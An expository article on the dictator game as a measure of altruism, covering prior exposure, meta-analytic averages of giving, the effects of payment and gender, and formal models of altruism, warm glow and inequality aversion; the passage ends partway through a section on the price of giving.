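# The Dictator Game as a Measure of Altruism, and the Effect of Prior Exposure to It

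## The rules of the game and three kinds of prior exposure

The dictator game is an experiment that economists and psychologists use to study generosity. One participant, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another participant, the recipient, who has no say. Researchers call the sum the endowment, or the stake, and the recipient's part the transfer. They have run the game hundreds of times since the 1980s, mostly with university students, and they commonly interpret the transfer as a measure of altruism, a willingness to give something up for someone else's benefit.

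One difficulty with that reading is that players may arrive with different experience. A student may have played the game before, taken part in thirty other experiments, or heard a lecturer explain that a self-interested player gives nothing. If any of this changes how much people give, the average transfer partly reflects the participants' past experience.

In a typical session, an experimenter sends half of the participants to room A and half to room B, and pairs each person in room A with a stranger in room B. The person in room A, the dictator, decides how much of $10 to transfer to the person in room B, the recipient. A dictator who transfers $3 keeps $7. The recipient cannot refuse the money, reply or return the favor. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the name "dictator game" "a bit of a misnomer" because only one person makes a decision.

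Economists predict that a dictator who cares only about money will give nothing. A dictator who starts with an endowment of *E* dollars and transfers *t* dollars keeps *E* − *t*. Nothing the recipient does can bring the transferred money back, so the dictator keeps the most when *t* is zero.

This prediction requires assuming that people are purely self-interested as well as rational. As List (2007) points out in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, the axioms of expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty) leave open whether a person cares about other people's income. Game theorists added the assumption of self-interest separately. So a dictator who gives away $3 of $10 may be acting rationally, if they would rather the stranger have the $3 than keep it themselves. The gift is evidence only against the assumption that people care solely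 about their own earnings.

### The ultimatum game and the fear of refusal

The dictator game is a simplified version of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a recipient. If the recipient accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the recipient refuses, both get nothing.

If both players cared only about money, the recipient would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. But in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experimental literature, Cooper and Kagel (2013) report that typical offers in developed economies are 40% to 50% of the sum. Recipients refuse smaller shares often enough that an offer of around 40% to 45% earns the proposer the most money.

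The recipient's power to refuse makes a generous offer hard to interpret. Suppose recipients refuse a $2 offer half the time and never refuse $4. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 then earns $4 on average (half of $8), while a proposer who offers $4 earns a sure $6. A person with no concern for the recipient would therefore offer $4, and so might a person who wanted to be reasonably fair.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, separated fairness from fear of refusal by taking away the recipient's right to refuse. If proposers are motivated only by fairness, offers should be the same in the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If they also fear refusal, offers should be lower in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. They ran both games, with and without real payment. Each pair divided $5 in some sessions and $10 in others,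 and the instructions said the money had been "provisionally allocated" to both of them.

With real payment, offers in the two games differed significantly, and doubling the money did not change this. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. But dictators did not simply maximize their own earnings. Bolton and colleagues report that in the paid $10 game, 79% of dictators gave something and 20% gave half. The two later accounts of the experiment differ on the most common choice. Bolton and colleagues report $3 for the $10 game, while Cooper and Kagel report zero for the dictator game without saying which stake they mean.

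The result has held up in wealthy countries. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many separate studies), reports a mean offer of 41.5% in ultimatum games and 25.3% in dictator games. It calls the extra amount that proposers offer to avoid refusal a "strategic gift". The estimated gap is almost eighteen percentage points in the most developed countries of the sample, but only about six in the least developed, which is not statistically significant. The clear difference that Forsythe and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect where they ran their experiment.

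Their comparison also removes only one self-interested reason for giving, the fear of refusal. A dictator may still worry about seeming greedy, or may give because the experimenter seems to expect it.

### The classroom question of 1986

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, gave a version of the dictator game to 161 students in an undergraduate psychology class at Cornell University. Each student had to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not refuse, and could either keep $18 and give $2 or split the money evenly. Of the 161 students, 122 (76%) chose the even split.

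That figure is far above the 20% who gave half in the paid $10 game, and the design helps to explain why. Students could give only $2 or $10, so one who thought $5 or $6 a decent gift could not give it. They also had little money at stake. Kahneman and colleagues paid only eight pairs, drawn at random, and Bolton and colleagues put the chance of payment at about 5%. At those odds, giving $10 instead of $2 cost a student 40 cents on average. List calls the choice hypothetical, which is slightly too strong because eight pairs were paid. Researchers today would hardly count it as a standard dictator game. *Social preferences across different populations* excludes studies that give dictators fewer than eight possible amounts.

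The students then faced a follow-up question, which Kahneman and colleagues cared about more. Each student who had not won payment was matched with two others, one who had split the $20 evenly and one who had kept $18. The student could take $5 and give $5 to the even splitter, leaving the person who had kept $18 with nothing, or take $6 and give $6 to the person who had kept $18, leaving the even splitter with nothing. 74% gave up the extra $1 to reward the even splitter. Students who had split evenly themselves were more likely to do so (88%) than those who had kept $18 (31%).

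This follow-up also involves dividing money with people who cannot refuse, but it differs from the dictator game. A dictator knows nothing about the recipient, whereas these students knew how each candidate had treated someone else, and a single choice both rewarded one person and punished another. The 74% figure is evidence that people will pay to uphold fairness, but it does not measure how much they would give a stranger.

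It also happens to include an early case of prior exposure, because everyone who answered the follow-up had made a dictator's choice minutes before. Kahneman and colleagues asked the same follow-up question of 32 students in another Cornell class who had not made that earlier choice, and 26 of them (81%) gave up the dollar. The two percentages are close, but the second class was small and all of its members received real payment, so we can learn little from the comparison about whether having just played mattered.

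### One-shot, anonymous, double-blind

In a one-shot dictator game, the two players interact only once, so the dictator cannot give in the hope of getting something back. The dictator may still have played before with someone else. For example, a student who plays a one-shot game with one stranger in October and another with a different stranger in May is no longer new to the game the second time.

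In an anonymous game, neither player learns who the other is, but the experimenter usually knows what each dictator gave, because someone has to count out the money. A dictator might therefore give to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter. Bolton and colleagues suggest that dictators may fear they won't be invited to future experiments if they get a reputation for greed.

A double-blind procedure hides each dictator's choice from the experimenter as well. In the one Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith devised in 1994, twelve dictators each received an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper. Each dictator went off alone, kept any ten of the twenty items, left the rest in the envelope and dropped it into a common box. Two more dictators got envelopes with twenty slips and no money, so an envelope full of paper did not prove that anyone had kept $10. Researchers disagree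 about how much such secrecy changes giving.

Experimenters also differ in how they assign roles. Usually half of the participants are dictators and the other half wait. Some experimenters instead ask everyone to decide as a dictator and draw the roles afterwards, which yields twice as many decisions from the same number of people. Each player then has a one-in-two chance of being the dictator, so a $3 gift costs the giver $1.50 on average and brings the recipient the same amount. A player who cares only about money should still give nothing, because the decision counts only if the draw makes that player the dictator. In another variant, everyone is a dictator to one person and a recipient from another, and collects two payments.

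These arrangements also affect the kind of prior exposure people have. When everyone decides, all participants think through a dictator's choice, but in the standard arrangement half the participants only receive. A researcher who later asks "have you taken part in a dictator game?" will therefore get a yes from people with quite different memories of it.

### Three kinds of prior exposure

Game experience means having already played the dictator game or one very like it. Marta, a nurse, answered an online survey last spring in which she divided $10 with a stranger. She has never joined another experiment or studied economics. If a researcher offers her the game again, she will know the rules, remember what she gave and may have changed her mind about how much to give.

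Laboratory experience means having taken part in many experiments of any kind. Owen, a history student, has been to thirty paid sessions of auctions, lotteries and memory tests at his university, none of which involved dividing money with anyone. He knows that experimenters pay what they promise and that he will never find out who his partner was. He may also have become good at guessing what a study is about, or begun to doubt that the partner exists.

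Economics training means having been taught economics or game theory, whether or not the person has ever played the dictator game. Ruth, for example, is in the second year of an economics degree and has never taken part in a laboratory experiment. Last week she heard a lecture on the ultimatum and dictator games, and she can derive the prediction that a self-interested dictator gives nothing.

Here, a naive participant is someone who has neither played the dictator game nor been taught about it. Owen meets this definition even though he has taken part in thirty experiments. Ruth has taken part in none, but she is not naive because her courses touched on the game. If they had not, she would be naive despite her training in economics.

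Knowing that someone studies economics reveals almost nothing about which kinds of exposure they have had. A student in the first week of the degree may have had none. Another may have joined the volunteer list during orientation and taken part in a dozen sessions before the first lecture on game theory. A student who heard about the dictator game in class, as Ruth did, has the training but has not played. A lecturer can also provide both in an hour, for example through the comparison of the two games that Cooper and Kagel recommend as a classroom exercise for undergraduates. By the final year, some students will have attended the lectures, played in class and earned money in the laboratory for three years. Students in other departments may be exposed too, since a biology student may take an economics course or play the game in a psychology class.

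Suppose a researcher finds that economics students give less than other students. Their courses may have made them less giving, which would be a training effect. They may have been less giving before they enrolled, which would be a selection effect. Or they may have played the game more often, or spent more hours in laboratories, than the students they are compared with.

In another experiment from the 1986 study, an ultimatum game over $10, 63% of a commerce (business) class in Canada offered an equal split, compared with 81% of psychology students who were paired with their own classmates. *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation*, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, cites this result alongside similar findings by Carter and Irons, who had found economics students more selfish than others in the ultimatum game. But commerce is a different subject from economics, the commerce students were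 bargaining with psychology students instead of one another, and a low offer in the ultimatum game may only mean that the proposer did not expect a refusal. The percentages also don't show whether the difference came from what the commerce students had learned or from what they were like when they arrived.

In *The games economists play*, Gerlach distinguishes three possible explanations for economics students' behavior: they may care less about fairness, have a different idea of what is fair, or expect less of other people and so feel less bound by a shared norm. Ruth could have any of these attitudes without ever having divided money in an experiment.

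Researchers can control for some prior exposure, but mostly within a single session. *Social preferences across different populations* excludes studies in which participants played another game beforehand, codes repeated play separately, and marks a sample as economists only when every participant studies economics. None of these steps would identify a student who had played a dictator game in a different laboratory the previous term.

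## How much people give

*Dictator games: a meta study* (Engel, 2011), still a standard reference, found that dictators give away 28.35% of the money on average. It pooled 616 treatments from 131 papers that had appeared by 2010. A treatment is a group of participants who all play under the same conditions, so one paper can supply several.

Engel recorded the average transfer for each treatment and, where he could, its standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance. Economists who later rechecked his data file counted 620 treatments and found an average transfer for 498 of them. The original papers gave a standard error for 191 of these, and one could be calculated from other published figures for 254 more. Engel's main regression therefore uses 445 treatments.

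Later collections, which include many newer experiments, have averages close to his. For *Are women more generous than men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021) collected researchers' raw data on the decisions of 15,016 dictators from 53 papers. The mean transfer to another person was 28.2%. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, reports 27.5% for ordinary giving games. *Social preferences across different populations* reports a slightly lower 25.3%, perhaps because that meta-analysis included only games with at least $4 of real money and excluded charities, earned endowments and any set-up that might reveal the dictator's identity.

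### Two ways to average the studies

Engel also calculated weighted averages, and the choice of weights mattered a great deal. One method gave 28.3% and the other 20.4%.

The lower figure comes from a fixed-effect calculation, which assumes that every study measures the same true value and that the results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1/*s*², where *s* is the study's standard error, so the most precise studies count most. A random-effects calculation allows the true value to differ from study to study and weights each one by 1/(*s*² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values.

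Suppose one study finds an average transfer of 15% with a standard error of 1 point, and another finds 35% with a standard error of 4 points. With fixed-effect weights, the first study counts sixteen times as much as the second, and the combined average is 16%. If the standard deviation between studies (τ) is 14 points, random-effects weights are nearly equal and the average is about 25%. Engel's 20.4% therefore means that the treatments with the smallest recorded standard errors tended to have low transfers.

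The random-effects figure makes more sense for the dictator game, because a treatment in which dictators earned their money does not measure the same quantity as one in which they gave to a charity. A more basic reason to distrust the fixed-effect figure of 20.4% is that economists who rechecked the data found errors in 286 of the 445 standard errors. Engel's most common mistake was to enter the standard deviation of individual transfers instead of the standard error of their mean. In a study of 100 people, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so this mistake would give the study a hundredth of its proper weight in the fixed-effect calculation. The plain average of 28.35% does not use standard errors, and only ten of the recorded means needed correcting.

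### Most of the variation lies between studies

Engel estimated that 97.1% of the variation in average giving among studies reflects real differences between the studies, and that chance accounts for the other 2.9%. These percentages describe study averages, so people in the same study may still give quite different amounts. In the data of Bilén and colleagues, transfers to another person have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

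A study of 100 dictators whose transfers have a standard deviation of 25 points has a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5 points and a sampling variance of 2.5² = 6.25. If that is 2.9% of the total variance, the variance between studies is 6.25 × 97.1/2.9, or about 209, which is a standard deviation of about 14 points. So a well-run study could easily find an average of 15% or 42%. The 97.1% figure also depends on the faulty standard errors, but the usual mistake made studies look noisier than they were, which would make the figure too low.

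Some of this variety comes from the field's history. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) recounts that experimental economists first wanted to test hypotheses and reproduce markets in the laboratory, and only later became interested in measuring preferences. An experimenter testing whether a rule change affects giving needs a control group, but it does not particularly need to resemble the control groups in other studies.

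Because giving varies across experiments, the overall average is an unreliable control group. *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* (2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people did one of two meditation exercises and then played the dictator game. Participants gave 42.2% after one exercise and 46.4% after the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. To find out whether both exercises had increased giving, the researchers compared these figures with a mean of 29.6% from a meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions. Both were higher, but this is weak evidence for an effect of meditation, because an online sample discussed below gave about 42% of £1 without meditating.

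### One hundred dictators

Engel also assembled the choices of individual dictators. Of these, 36.11% gave nothing, 16.74% gave half and 5.44% gave everything.

Of 100 such dictators with $10 each, 36 would keep all of it, 17 would give $5 and 5 would give the whole $10. The other 42 would give other amounts, averaging about $3.50 if the group as a whole gives 28.35%.

Hardly anyone in this group gives the average amount of $2.84. The average falls between the two most common choices, nothing and half, and in many experiments dictators can only give whole dollars. It is also hard to tell from the average how behavior changes when giving rises or falls. If the average rises by 5 percentage points, or 50 cents per dictator, everyone might have given 50 cents more, or ten of the 36 who gave nothing might have switched to an even split while the other 90 dictators gave the same as before. The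 first would suggest a general increase in generosity, and the second that a few people have started to follow a different rule.

The two decimal places suggest more accuracy than the data have. Many papers print only a bar chart of the transfers, and Engel rebuilt part of the individual data from such charts. If the first bar covers transfers from 0% to 10%, the chart doesn't show how many dictators gave nothing and how many gave 5%. The raw data of Bilén and colleagues avoid this problem and show the same two clusters, at nothing and at half, when the recipient is another person. When the recipient is a charity, a substantial share of dictators give everything.

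### What raises and lowers the average

Engel coded 24 features of the treatments and relied mainly on a meta-regression, which estimates how the average transfer depends on those features. Experimenters have to settle many details that they aren't studying. A researcher who wants to compare men and women, for example, must still decide whether to recruit students and how many rounds to play. These decisions vary enough across hundreds of treatments to estimate the effect of each one while holding the others constant.

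The table gives some of his estimates, in percentage points of the endowment, next to those the later team got from the same regression after correcting the data.

| Feature of the treatment | Engel's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator earned the endowment | −17.4 | −17.2 |
| Recipient already has money | −17.3 | −12.7 |
| Recipient is needy or otherwise deserving | +8.6 | +13.4 |
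| Recipient helped to earn the money | +12.8 | +12.7 |
| Several recipients | +14.8 | +11.1 |
| Repeated play | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Student participants | −10.4 | −11.9 |
| Children | −11.7 | −10.3 |
| Middle-aged participants | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Old participants | +33.6 | +32.5 |
| Developing country | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| Indigenous society | −0.9 | +0.2 |

All of these are statistically significant in both columns except the ones for middle age, developing countries and indigenous societies.

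The dictator's claim to the money has one of the largest effects on giving. In most experiments the dictator receives the $10 without earning it. If dictators first have to earn it, for example by answering quiz questions, Engel's estimate implies that they give $1.74 less. Dictators also give more to someone who is needy or who helped to earn the money, and less to someone who already has some. Most people would find these differences reasonable in ordinary life, and they are hard to explain if a transfer reflects a fixed amount of altruism that a person brings to every game.

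Repeated play here means several rounds within one experiment, not returning to the laboratory months later. Engel's list of features does not include whether participants had played the game before they arrived.

The estimates are correlations across studies, and this matters most for age. A researcher who recruits retirees may also have to change the place, the instructions or the way of paying, and the regression can separate these influences only if Engel coded them. An extra 33.6 points for old people would more than double the average transfer. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan*, which uses a much larger data set of 120 samples and 103,829 people, reports only small linear effects of age in both behavior and self-reports. It covers many kinds of helpful behavior besides dictator games, so it doesn't directly contradict Engel, but his estimate probably depends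 a good deal on the particular studies that included old people.

In Engel's regression, children give about 12 points less. This doesn't necessarily mean that more of them give nothing. Among roughly 400 schoolchildren in *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (2025), 9.93% gave nothing, compared with 36% of the dictators in Engel's individual data, and 32.45% gave at least half.

When Engel simply ranked societies by how developed they were, dictators in the less developed ones gave significantly more. This effect disappears in the regression with all 24 features, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Field research had pointed in the opposite direction from the simple ranking. *Social preferences across different populations* recounts that Henrich and his colleagues ran ultimatum and dictator games in small-scale societies and found higher offers in both games where people were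 more involved in markets. Together, these results don't support a general claim that poorer societies are more or less generous.

The 24 features account for about half of the variation between studies (48% in Engel's regression and 54% after the corrections). The rest must come from things Engel did not or could not code, such as the wording of the instructions or who volunteered. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) also reran the analysis and found it robust except for the coding of the take option, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

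### Students and everyone else

Most dictators in the early experiments were university students, who may not be typical. In Engel's simple comparison, students give less than other people, and the gap remains in the meta-regression, at 10.4 points, or 11.9 after the corrections. But in one of Engel's models with controls, students appear to give more than non-students.

A reversal like this can happen because students differ from non-students in other ways, above all in age. Suppose that students give 28%, non-students in their twenties give 25%, and retired people give 60%. If half of the non-students in the data are retired and the other half are in their twenties, non-students average 42.5% and students seem much less generous. But students give 3 points more than non-students of their own age. How much of the gap is attributed to age, and how much to being a student, may therefore depend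 on how a model adjusts for age.

Students probably give less than a cross-section of the adult population, so average transfers from student samples are likely to underestimate what people in general would give. It is uncertain whether being a student contributes to the difference. Students are also the easiest people for experimenters to recruit repeatedly, and Engel had no information about earlier participation, so part of the apparent student effect could be an effect of laboratory experience.

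### Who decides, and who only receives

Engel's regression also left out how experimenters assign the roles, which determines whether half of the participants decide, as is standard, or all of them do. The economists who corrected Engel's standard errors read the instructions from all 131 papers to find out which arrangement each treatment used.

People gave 4.6 points less than in the standard arrangement when everyone both gave and received. They gave 4.8 points less when a draw determined the roles, although this difference was only marginally significant.

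The difference also depends on the price of giving. Some experiments multiply the dictator's gift, so with a multiplier of 2, a gift of $1 brings the recipient $2. When everyone both gives and receives, the estimated difference from the standard game is −13.8 + 8.3*m* points, where *m* is the multiplier. People therefore give an estimated 5.5 points less than in the standard game at a multiplier of 1, and 2.8 points more at a multiplier of 2.

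Grech and Nax had predicted something like this in 2020. Suppose a dictator in the standard game has $10 and wants both players to end up with the same amount. If the multiplier is 1, the dictator should give $5. If it is 2, the dictator should give only $3.33, which leaves both players with $6.67. A dictator who cares about equality therefore gives less as the multiplier rises. Now suppose both players start with $10 and can give to each other. Each ends up with $10 if both keep their money, and with $20 if both give everything and the multiplier is 2. They end up equal either way, so someone who cares about equality has no reason to hold back when giving makes both players richer.

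Experiments designed to compare the arrangements found that they affect giving, but in different directions. Grech and Nax, who recruited participants through an online platform, found more giving when everyone gave and received. Later experiments with an elite American sample and a representative one found less giving under that arrangement. We can't correct an average for the arrangement by adding a fixed number of points without knowing who the participants were.

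### Women and men

Women give slightly more than men. Engel estimated the difference at 5.8 percentage points from published results. Researchers are more likely to report a gender difference when they find one, which is partly why Bilén and colleagues used raw data, including data from studies that had recorded gender but never analyzed it. They found a difference of 4 points overall.

The difference between women and men depends on the recipient. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to another person, which is 23 cents out of $10, and 10.9 points more to a charity. People also gave much more to charities overall, 48.0% on average. The gender gap for charities shrinks to 8 points without a single study in which dictators could only keep everything or give everything. Bilén and colleagues suggest that giving to a charity may have more to do with empathy, and giving to an anonymous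 participant more to do with the idea that an even split is fair.

Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović also found women significantly more generous, even after controlling for other features of the experiments, in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (2022). This is the meta-analysis of 136 conditions that supplied the benchmark for the meditation study. In 2018 Falk and colleagues published a survey of about 80,000 people around the world that included questions about their willingness to give. Women were more willing by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same difference Bilén and colleagues found for giving to another person.

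A difference this small is very hard to detect in one experiment. The median study of giving to another person had 130 participants, and so a 9% chance of detecting a 2.3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would require about 3,200 participants. The dozens of small studies that found no difference between men and women therefore don't show that there is none, and a small study that did find one has probably overestimated it. The same calculation applies to any comparison of two groups of dictators, including people who have played before and people who haven't.

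The gender difference may also depend on how roles are assigned. In a representative American sample, women were more generous than men when everyone both gave and received, but less generous in the standard game. Bilén and colleagues included both kinds of experiment, so their 2.3-point average may combine differences in opposite directions.

### Real and imaginary money

People might be more generous with hypothetical money. In Engel's original regression, dictators who played for real money gave only 1 point less than those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. With corrected data and the arrangement of roles taken into account, the difference grew to 3.4 points and was significant.

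In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) tested whether payment affects giving, using 1,195 British residents recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant decided how to divide £1 with a stranger, and a draw determined who was the dictator. The researchers told each participant, at random, that everyone would be paid, that one in ten would be paid, or that the payment was hypothetical.

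The average transfer was about 42% in all three groups. Over 60% of participants gave half and only about 10% gave nothing, so this sample looks very different from Engel's 100 dictators. Hypothetical money affected only the spread of the transfers. Even splits were 6 to 10 points more common than with real money in most comparisons, and gifts of the whole pound were 2 to 3 points less common. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had instead expected people to answer more erratically when nothing was at stake.

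The £1 stake may have been too small to matter. In 2025 the same team repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people. Those certain of payment gave 31.4%, those with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, and those with hypothetical money gave 41.1%. The second experiment took place four years after the first, and its sample was older and had fewer women. Its participants also went straight to the dictator game, whereas the first group had already done tasks on patience and risk. None of these differences explains why giving fell only among those certain of payment. With about a hundred people in each group, the size of the drop remains uncertain.

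The team also checked whether people understood the word "hypothetical". They gave 299 new participants one of three versions of the instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Participants who read that the payments were hypothetical put the chance at 30% on average, and fewer than three in ten ruled it out. Those asked to imagine the situation gave an average of 40%. Only the plain statement that the money was not real worked reasonably well, with an average of 10%. Nearly all participants passed an attention check at the end, so carelessness probably doesn't explain these answers.

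The version published in 2026, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, suggests that hypothetical and paid experiments may often give similar results partly because many people in the hypothetical group think they may be paid. The comparison is then partly between two groups who both expect money. The instructions seemed to affect giving. Participants who read that the money was not real gave £2.03 of £5, while those who read that it was hypothetical gave £1.64. Participants who were almost certain that the money was real gave the least, but there were only 24 of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

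## The motives a gift can express

A gift of $3 out of $10 does not show why the dictator gave it. Economists and psychologists have proposed several motives and written most of them as formulas, which can be used to work out what each motive predicts.

### Two definitions of altruism

Economists call people altruistic if someone else's payoff enters their own utility, the number a model assigns to an outcome to represent how much a person prefers it. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the simplest formula:

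*u* = *x* + *a* · *y*

Here *x* is the amount the dictator ends up with, *y* is the amount the recipient ends up with, and *a* is how much the dictator values a dollar for the recipient relative to a dollar for themselves. If the dictator gives *g* out of $10, the formula becomes 10 − (1 − *a*)*g*. A dictator with *a* = 0.3 cares about the recipient but still keeps everything, because each dollar given loses them 70 cents' worth of utility. A dictator with *a* above 1 gives everything.

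So the simplest formula can't produce a $3 gift. It needs one more assumption, that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Economists often use logarithms for this:

*u* = (1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *y*

The best gift out of $10 is then 10*a* dollars, so a dictator with *a* = 0.3 gives exactly $3.

Many psychologists and philosophers define altruism more strictly, by what a person ultimately wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes ultimate desires from instrumental ones, in which a person wants something only as a means to something else. Suppose Nina gives $3 because she wants the stranger to be better off, with no further aim, and Sam gives $3 because he expects to feel guilty if he doesn't. By the stricter definition only Nina is an altruist, because Sam cares about the stranger's money only as a means to his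 own peace of mind. An economist who saw their choices would give both *a* = 0.3.

A third dictator might give $3 purely out of duty. On the encyclopedia's account, an ultimate desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor altruistic.

A dictator game can't distinguish between these three people, because they all make the same choice. At best, the transfer measures altruism in the economist's sense, and only if the researcher can rule out the other motives below.

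### Warm glow

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, suggested that donors may want a "warm glow", a satisfaction from the act of giving itself. If donors cared only about how much a charity received, taxing each of them a dollar and passing it to the charity would lead each to give a dollar less. Real donors cut their gifts by much less, which a warm glow could explain.

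Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, write the combined motive, impure altruism, as

*u* = (1 − *a* − *b*) ln *x* + *a* ln *y* + *b* ln *g*

where *b* is the strength of the warm glow. In the ordinary dictator game the recipient starts with nothing, so *y* and *g* are the same number and the last two terms merge. The best gift out of $10 is 10(*a* + *b*) dollars. A pure altruist with *a* = 0.3 gives $3, and so does someone who feels nothing but a warm glow with *b* = 0.3.

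The two motives lead to different gifts when the recipient has money from another source. Bolton and Katok gave some dictators $18 and their recipients $2, and other dictators $15 and their recipients $5. A pure altruist with *a* = 0.3 wants the recipient to end up with $6 of the $20 total, and therefore gives $4 in the first case and $1 in the second. The gift falls by the full $3 that the experimenter moved to the recipient. A warm-glow giver with *b* = 0.3 gives 30% of whatever they have, so their gift falls only from $5.40 to $4.50.

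Gifts in the experiment fell by about 74% of the amount moved, or roughly $2.20. Bolton and Katok concluded that their participants felt both motives.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues argue that a single comparison like this can't show how strong each motive is. When others give little, much of the need remains, and altruism can be the stronger motive. As others give more, the need shrinks but the warm glow from one's own gift does not, so the remaining gifts increasingly reflect warm glow. The researchers therefore measured the effect of others' giving twice. They paired each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire, and explained that the American Red Cross would use donations to buy the child books. The researchers also paid for some books themselves and varied how much they contributed.

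Moving a dollar from the participant to the book fund reduced the participant's gift by 97 cents when the researchers paid little into the fund, and by 82 cents when they paid more. Both altruism and warm glow were therefore present, but warm glow was weak, with an average weight less than a twentieth of altruism's. Only 9% of participants acted on warm glow alone.

These participants gave to a child who had lost belongings in a fire. A student in room B with no particular need is a much less moving recipient, so the balance of motives could be different. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues don't extend their finding to every kind of charity.

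### Inequality aversion

Perhaps dictators don't mind about the recipient's welfare as such and simply dislike the gap between $10 and nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known model of this kind. For two players it is

*u* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when the other person has more, and the second, weighted by β, applies when the other person has less. Later researchers often call α "envy" and β "guilt". Fehr and Schmidt assume that falling behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with β above 1 would destroy a dollar of their own just to reduce their lead.

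Now let a dictator with $10 give *g*, up to $5. The dictator keeps 10 − *g*, the recipient gets *g*, and the gap is 10 − 2*g*. Utility is

*u* = 10 − *g* − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + *g*(2β − 1)

The gift appears only in the last term, which is linear, so each dollar up to the fifth has the same effect on the dictator's utility. Giving a dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which raises utility if 2β is more than 1. The best gift is therefore $5 if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5. Past $5 the recipient is ahead, and each further dollar lowers the dictator's utility by 1 + 2α, so nobody gives more than half.

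A $2 gift fits the model only if β is exactly 0.5, when all gifts from nothing to $5 are equally good for the dictator. Fehr and Schmidt discuss this problem in their own paper. They cite Forsythe and colleagues' experiment, in which about 60% of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half, and say that the data clearly refute their model's prediction.

They solve this by letting the discomfort grow faster as the gap widens. If the penalty is the square of the gap divided by 24, for example, the best gift is $2. Narrowing the gap from $10 to $6 is worth the $2 given up, but narrowing it further is not worth giving more. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) solves the same problem by treating the value of money as nonlinear.

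A rival model, which Bolton and Ockenfels published in 2000, has the opposite problem. It assumes that people care about their share of the total, and that their discomfort with inequality fades smoothly to zero as the split approaches 50–50. Near an even split, a few extra cents are worth more to the dictator than the slight discomfort of keeping them, so the dictator should always give slightly less than half. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, point out that the model therefore can't explain an exactly even split, one of the two most common choices.

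The linear model can't predict anything without values for β. Fehr and Schmidt assumed, to fit earlier ultimatum games, that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% a β of 0.25 and 40% a β of 0.6. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured β directly. They had British students make 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and an equal amount for both, ranging from £0 to £20 each. A student who refuses £11 each but accepts £12 each is indifferent at about £11.50, which gives β = 1 − 11.5/20, or about 0.43.

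Of the 61 students with consistent answers, 56% had a β of 0.5 or more. The linear model predicts that they would all give half in an ordinary dictator game, but only 17% of the dictators in Engel's data did. The students' β also did little to predict their behavior in other games. According to the model, anyone with a β above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game. Of the 33 such students, 18 did, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower β, and the difference was not statistically significant. The total number of students who offered half was close to the number with a high β, so the model looked accurate for the group as a whole, but Blanco and colleagues found that many of them were not the same students.

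*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) finds an average β of 0.29 and an average α of 0.43 across 85 estimates from 26 articles. A dictator with the average β loses 42 cents' worth of utility with every dollar given, so they keep the whole $10. The linear model predicts giving only by people whose β is well above average. The estimates vary a lot with the task and the participants, and 16 of the 85 estimates of β are negative, which would mean that people enjoy being ahead.

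In the standard game, each of the first five dollars given benefits the recipient and narrows the gap between the players, so altruists and inequality-averse people behave alike. The altruism a researcher infers from giving alone therefore depends on the formula chosen, and *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that the inference is unreliable.

### Varying the price of giving

Some people care about the total the two players receive, however it is divided. In the standard game the total is $10 whatever the dictator does, so this concern is no reason to give. It shows up in the dictator's choices only when the recipient gets more or less than the dictator gives up.

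Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this idea to infer each person's preferences. Their 176 participants each made eight decisions, or eleven in one group, about how to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person. A token could be worth more to one player than to the other. One decision read "Divide 60 tokens: Hold at 1 point each, and Pass at 2 points each". Each point was worth 10 cents. The price of giving the other person one point ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. Afterwards the experimenters picked one of each participant's decisions at random and carried it out.

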